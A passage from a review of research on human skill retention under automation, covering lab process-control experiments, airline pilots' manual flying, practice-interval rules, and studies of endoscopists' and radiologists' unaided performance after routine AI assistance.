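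Alternating had a clearer benefit for workload. In the final session, on a scale from 0 to 20, the manual group rated its workload at 2.6, the alternating group at 3.9 and the group that had used the aid in between at 5.7. The aid group's rating was significantly higher than each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. The manual group took 6.8 minutes, the alternating group 8.9 and the aid group 10.1, but only the difference between the manual and aid groups was significant. Occasional manual work may therefore make returning to it less demanding, even when it doesn't make people noticeably more accurate.

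These results may not apply to diagnostic aids. The tablet did the whole calculation, so students practised little besides entering numbers, whereas people who check a diagnosis keep up some of their diagnostic skill. The AutoCAMS experiments could have tested alternation directly, but the aided groups used the aid in every block between the first and the last.

### A model of short manual intervals

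Researchers have also proposed returning a task to people to keep them attentive during a single session. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues) described adaptive automation as a way to keep the benefits of automation while limiting drawbacks such as a reduced ability to revert to manual control. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found support for short manual intervals when they temporarily handed an engine-monitoring task back to people, who then monitored the automation better.

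*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), by Farrell and Lewandowsky, offers a psychological explanation for such effects. Connectionist models represent what a person has learned as links between simple units, and each experience changes the strength of those links. When a person responds to a fault, the link between that fault and that response can grow stronger, but if the automation always responds first, the person can learn to do nothing.

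A learning rule much simpler than the published model shows why a few manual trials could help. Suppose the link has a strength between 0 and 1. Each fault the person handles moves the strength a fifth of the way towards 1, and each fault the automation handles moves it a fifth of the way towards 0.

| Events (invented numbers) | Strength of the link afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start, after manual training | 0.90 |
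| Automation handles 10 faults | 0.10 |
| Person handles 3 faults | 0.54 |
| Automation handles 10 more faults | 0.06 |

Three manual faults undo much of the effect of ten automated ones, but the benefit soon fades once the automation takes over again. Under this rule, the spacing of practice matters as well as the amount. If a person handles three faults in a row after every nine automated ones, the link eventually varies between 0.52 and 0.07, compared with 0.34 and 0.17 if the person handles one fault after every three automated ones. Both schedules give the same amount of practice, but spreading it out keeps the link from falling as low, which helps when nobody knows when the automation will fail.

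Farrell and Lewandowsky showed that their model could account for several established findings about complacency, including the basic decline in monitoring under automation and the effects of task complexity, variable automation reliability, and intermittently returning control to the operator. All of these findings concern monitoring. A model that explains why operators stop responding to a familiar signal does not necessarily explain how long they will remember how to tell a leaking valve from a blocked one. Short manual intervals could keep an operator alert during a shift but provide too little practice to preserve rarely used diagnostic skills.

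### Airline pilots flying without automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had relied on automation for years and averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. They flew with different parts of the automation switched off, including the flight management computer, which follows the planned route and sets up each stage of it.

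The researchers expected people to retain some skills better than others because of a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer. After four months without flying, its participants could still scan instruments and handle the controls well, but they were much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of where they were.

The 747 pilots showed a similar pattern. The upper part of the table covers an arrival flown by hand without automated guidance, and the lower part covers an approach and abandoned landing in which pilots had to navigate without the flight management computer.

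| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Stay on course | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Keep the assigned speed | 7 of 48 |
| Keep the assigned altitude | 5 of 48 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude on the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation task without making any of the errors the researchers recorded. Most pilots could still operate the radio navigation equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and remembering what to do next, tasks the computer normally does for them.

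Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that warns pilots of such failures. Pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong but diagnosed the fault less consistently. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 remarked on the problem and 13 diagnosed it, but only 11 checked the other altimeters and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. Nine pilots diagnosed the faulty heading indicator. Fifteen recognized that the airspeed readings were unreliable, but all except one had by then let the aircraft approach a stall, and half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

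Recent practice could explain part of the difference between hand-flying and navigation. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but with a display showing them which way to steer, whereas none practised navigating by radio beacons. But only two at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the steering display off, and the group still flew fairly well that way. This supports the view that thoroughly learned control skills last a long time. Practice did not always help with diagnosis. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the instrument faults no better than the others, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

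The researchers suggested that pilots might keep their navigation skills by mentally following what the computer does. Roughly every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of .56. With 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .09 to .83, so the relationship could be weak or very strong. The correlation also doesn't establish that years of inattention had eroded the skill, since pilots whose minds wandered in the simulator might always have been less careful navigators.

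The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers in less automated aircraft, and the researchers had no earlier scores for the pilots they tested. The researchers could therefore show that these pilots navigated badly by hand, but not how much their skill had declined.

Hand-flying may also suffer more than the 747 pilots' results suggest. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, those pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments after abandoning a landing. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills, from a test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew a precision approach by hand. Recent flight practice predicted their performance better than total experience or time since flight school, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*.

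### The opposite pattern in AutoCAMS

In the daytime AutoCAMS experiment with three aids, diagnosis held up better than manual control. The students probably did not forget how to control the oxygen during the two hours in which an aid did it for them. In the 2000 experiment on disuse, which used a very similar task, people who had trained for about six hours still controlled the system well after eight months. A better explanation is that the AutoCAMS students missed practice they still needed. This would not apply to the pilots, who had finished learning to fly by hand long before.

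The AutoCAMS students also kept practising diagnosis by checking the aid, while the pilots may have had less practice at navigation. Airlines expect pilots to monitor the flight management computer, but it will fly the route even if they don't.

When people get no practice at all, remembered procedures seem to fade sooner than continuous control. The 1971 flying experiment showed this, and the procedure-trained group in the 2000 experiment also became slower at diagnosis while controlling the system well. The students who had to start up the waste-water plant from memory lost most of their performance within weeks. But these experiments differed greatly in how long people trained and whether they could consult a guide, so the type of skill is only one possible reason for the difference.

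### Choosing a practice interval

Some regulators set minimum amounts of recent practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* describes US rules that require reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep their active status. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

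These rules ensure recent time on the job, but the required shifts and landings don't necessarily include unaided diagnosis. An operator could spend every required shift confirming the conclusions of a reliable diagnostic aid. The nuclear rules partly address this by requiring annual practice of certain abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. In aviation, a 2016 government audit found that the regulator was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots fly by hand.

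The experiments do not support any particular practice interval. Only Volz varied how often people returned to manual work, and her groups differed in both the amount and the timing of manual practice. The manual group had five sessions by hand, the alternating group had three, and the remaining group had two. To find a good interval, researchers would need to give groups the same number of unaided faults at different intervals, tell participants when they were wrong, and then take the aid away without notice.

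No single practice interval would suit every skill. Two or three weeks was far too long for students who had to start a plant from memory after two hours of training, while operators with more training and a written guide managed familiar faults fairly well after eight months. Bainbridge's suggestion that operators do some manual work in every shift may be a sensible way to keep them in touch with the process, but these experiments don't show that people need to practise that often to retain their skills.

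Plants can instead test their operators without the aid and adjust the practice schedule to the results. If operators can diagnose a rare fault after one month but not after three, they need to practise it more often than every three months. The tests should use faults that the operators haven't just rehearsed and should record how long the correct repair takes, because slower diagnosis was the main sign of forgetting in the procedure-trained group. Leaving some work unaided may not be enough, since after AI was introduced, endoscopists found fewer precancerous growths in the procedures they still did without it than they had before.

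## Endoscopists' unaided performance after routine use of AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but the patients and the centres' work changed at the same time, and two other colonoscopy studies found no decline.

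### The adenoma detection rate

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while withdrawing the camera. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer, so a patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers, but the rate also depends on how many of their patients have adenomas.

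The AI marked suspected growths on the screen, but the endoscopist still had to move the camera, judge each mark and remove the growth. The centres introduced the system in November and December 2021 as part of a randomised trial, and from then on the equipment switched it on or off according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the introduction with those from AI-free days in the three months after it. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

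The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma or cancer found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6 percentage points from 28.4%, a relative fall of about 21%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be quite small or nearly twice as large as the one observed.

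The detection rate with AI on is also surprisingly low. In an earlier trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same device raised detection by a relative 20% or so. If it had worked equally well here, and nothing else had changed, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 34% of patients with AI on. Something seems to have lowered detection whether the AI was on or off. Less thorough inspection could explain this, because the AI can mark only what the camera shows, but so could a change in the patients.

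### Other changes that winter

The trial assigned AI by date, but only after AI was introduced. No centre continued without AI as a control, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have contributed to the decline in unaided performance.

The later group of patients included more men (45.4%, up from 38.0%), who have adenomas more often than women. It was also slightly younger, with a median age of 59, down from 62, and doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. After the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were 60 or over, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than in the earlier group (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Age and sex are therefore unlikely to explain the result. But the researchers could not fully adjust for the reason for the colonoscopy, which was unknown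 for 37% of patients.

A larger disruption came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This let the centres take more non-screening patients from their waiting lists, and the number of non-screening colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients who had been waiting longer, or whose cases were less urgent, may have had fewer adenomas than others of the same age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and general trends over time as possible explanations.

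Critics also objected that the study had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel. Endoscopists who hurried would have missed more even if they had not lost any skill. But routine AI use could still be responsible, because endoscopists used to its help might inspect the bowel faster even when working without it.

The design rules out a change of staff as the explanation, since the researchers included only endoscopists who had worked in both periods. A long-term decline unrelated to AI is also unlikely to show up within six months in doctors this experienced.

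Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. The published counts give these unaided rates for each centre:

| Centre | Before AI | After its introduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledged that regression to the mean could explain the large falls at centres 1 and 3. But it should also have raised rates at the centres that started low, and those fell too. The fall also varied between doctors. The five female endoscopists' rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. With so few doctors, it's hard to know whether AI affected some much more than others or whether a few unusual records produced most of the result.

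*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes a staggered randomised study, which would deal with most of these problems. If centres adopted AI at randomly chosen dates, researchers could use the centres still waiting to measure how a new season or a suspended screening programme affects detection without AI.

### Small adenomas and advanced ones

According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, critics also found it hard to reconcile a real loss of skill with the study's secondary outcomes, which did not decline significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds because one of those outcomes, the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy, fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, almost the same relative fall as in the detection rate. The decline was not statistically significant (p = .071) because the number of adenomas varies so much from patient to patient.

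The number of advanced adenomas, which are generally larger or closer to becoming cancer, hardly changed (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). They are so rare that a fall of nearly half could have gone undetected. Even if the number was stable, a doctor who searches less carefully would probably miss small growths first. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the endoscopists got worse, but it is a reason to doubt that patients were harmed as much as a 21% fall suggests.

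In a letter to the journal, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov raised concerns about serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer, most of which the study had not counted. Budzyń and two co-authors agreed in their reply that the decline might be larger for these lesions because they take more effort to spot. In another letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may reallocate their skills, concentrating on exposing the whole bowel lining or judging what they find while AI detects growths. That is possible, but better exposure should have raised detection on AI days, and the 25.3% rate on those days shows no sign of an increase.

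In the same reply, Budzyń and his co-authors said their study was designed to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. They also repeated a warning that if doctors who use AI get worse without it, existing trials will make AI look more helpful than it is, because the unaided half of each trial represents ordinary care poorly. In the Polish data, AI seems to add about 3 percentage points to the detection rate when compared with unaided work in the same months, but detection with AI was no better than before the centres introduced it.

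### An absent aid instead of a failed one

In AutoCAMS, people lost their aid during a session and had to manage faults as they arose. The Polish endoscopists' aid was off on certain days but had not failed. They could see that it was off, and they did each examination without it from the start. Surprise and poor situation awareness, which can explain slow recovery in the laboratory, therefore explain little of this result.

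Lack of practice is not a convincing explanation either. These doctors had decades of experience and still performed 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, whereas the AutoCAMS students were still learning when the aid took over part of their work. If AI did cause the decline, a change in effort or attention seems more likely than forgetting. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cited an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI assistance, but it doesn't show whether the habit persists once the aid is off.

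The study has a clear advantage over laboratory experiments because it followed experienced clinicians treating real patients over several months. However, nobody knows how many adenomas there were to find, because the records don't include those the endoscopists missed. In AutoCAMS experiments, by contrast, researchers set the faults and can match them between blocks.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

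*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study closer to the block design of AutoCAMS. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

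| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The study does not rule out a moderate decline, since a fall from 28.3% to about 23% would fit the data. A 15% or 20% reduction in the odds would be compatible with both the Norwegian and the Polish results.

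Losing the AI may also have had little effect on the experienced Norwegians. It had not improved their detection, and some endoscopists disliked its sound signal. People who pay little attention to an aid are unlikely to perform worse without it. The inexperienced doctors did benefit from the AI, but they were still learning during the study, which lasted years, and their learning could have hidden some harm. Three of the seven also performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

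Pedersen and colleagues suggested that the two studies' results differ because of when they measured unaided performance. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any harm might therefore disappear once people stop using the aid.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. Kudo, Ide and colleagues followed endoscopists at one hospital from 2021 to 2023 in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. Half the examination rooms had AI, and the doctors worked both with and without it throughout, much as the Polish doctors did. The researchers analysed 4,712 patients, half of them examined with AI, after matching the two groups on recorded characteristics. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI kept up a higher rate in their unaided work, and the rest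 showed no significant change. However, ordinary learning over the three years could have offset some harm, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

An exchange of letters about this study shows how hard it is to compare groups of patients. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 in an equally large group examined with AI. They suggested that AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answered that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so AI would hardly have affected whether doctors saw them, and that the patients had probably differed in ways the matching missed. If they are right, the groups of Polish patients, which nobody had matched, could easily have differed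 too.

### Radiologists rereading the same scans

Radiologists can read the same images twice, so differences between patients can't explain a change in their performance. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, studied three senior radiologists who had used AI for about 26 months to find nodules (small spots that may be cancer) in chest scans. The radiologists stopped using AI and reread 980 scans they had reported before they had it, then read them again after three months without it.

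| Reading, always without AI | Scans with at least one reported nodule |
|---|---|
| Original report, before AI | 37.8% |
| After about 26 months of AI use | 26.5% |
| After three more months without AI | 43.2% |

The drop of 11 percentage points is larger than the one in Poland, and differences between the patients cannot explain it. It came mainly from nodules of 5 millimetres or less. The recovery fits the idea that the harm is temporary, which could also help explain the Norwegian result. The experienced doctors' last phase there came on average about four months after their AI phase, so any brief dip would have had little effect on the figures.

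But Wu and colleagues had no independent check of which scans contained nodules, so part of the 11-point drop could be false alarms that the radiologists no longer raised. The final rate is also well above the original one, which a simple return of lost skill would not explain. The radiologists may have remembered some scans, or become more willing to report tiny spots once they knew that the study was about nodules. The original reports were part of patients' care and the rereadings were research, so the radiologists may not have been equally careful with both. With three participants, one person's change of habit could shift the averages considerably.

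### Novices who lose AI partway through

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled experiments that had the opposite result. Medical trainees at a Chinese hospital learned to judge whether lung nodules in scans were malignant. In one experiment with 240 trainees, the researchers randomly assigned a third to have AI assistance for the first 15 scans and none for the next 15. This group judged 87.7% of the last 15 scans correctly, compared with 77.8% for a control group that had worked unaided throughout.

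The control group had practised on the first 15 scans without AI, so in this task people learned more from seeing the AI's answers than from working alone. The AI outlined each nodule, estimated the probability that it was malignant and listed measurements such as its volume. Novices often don't know which features matter, and could learn this from these examples. In another experiment, with 336 trainees, some saw the AI's analysis only during a 25-minute workshop. They later diagnosed 71.0% of scans correctly without it, compared with 67.8% for those whose workshop had no AI.

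Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) also reported, in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better. But they compared only six people, so differences in talent could account for much of the result.

These findings are compatible with a decline among experts. The trainees still had a lot to learn after a one-hour lecture and a short workshop, so they had little skill to lose. Fifteen scans are also too few for anyone to come to rely on an aid.

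### Whether people notice their own decline

If people's unaided performance does fall, they may not know it. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) proposed this hypothesis in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, without data of their own. Someone who stops doing a task knows they are out of practice, but a radiologist who works with AI still reads scans every day and gets good results, so nothing prompts them to wonder how much of their success is due to the aid.

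Endoscopists get even less warning of a decline in their unaided performance. The Polish endoscopists performed an average of 34 unaided colonoscopies each after the introduction of AI. At the old detection rate, a doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients, and at the new rate in about eight. Chance alone often produces a difference of two, and a doctor who misses a growth does not learn of it from the patient's result.

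None of these studies tests the hypothesis. Budzyń and colleagues took their data from examination records, which can't show what the doctors believed about their own skill. A study by He and colleagues compared participants' confidence with their accuracy. The average gap was 10.2 percentage points among trainees who had seen AI in the workshop and then worked unaided, and 13.6 points among those who never had it. But the AI had made the first group more accurate, so they had no decline to overlook.

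To test this directly, researchers would ask experienced users to predict their unaided score shortly before losing the aid, then compare the prediction with the result. They would also need a comparison group that had never used the aid, because users who misjudge their ability may have done so before they had it.
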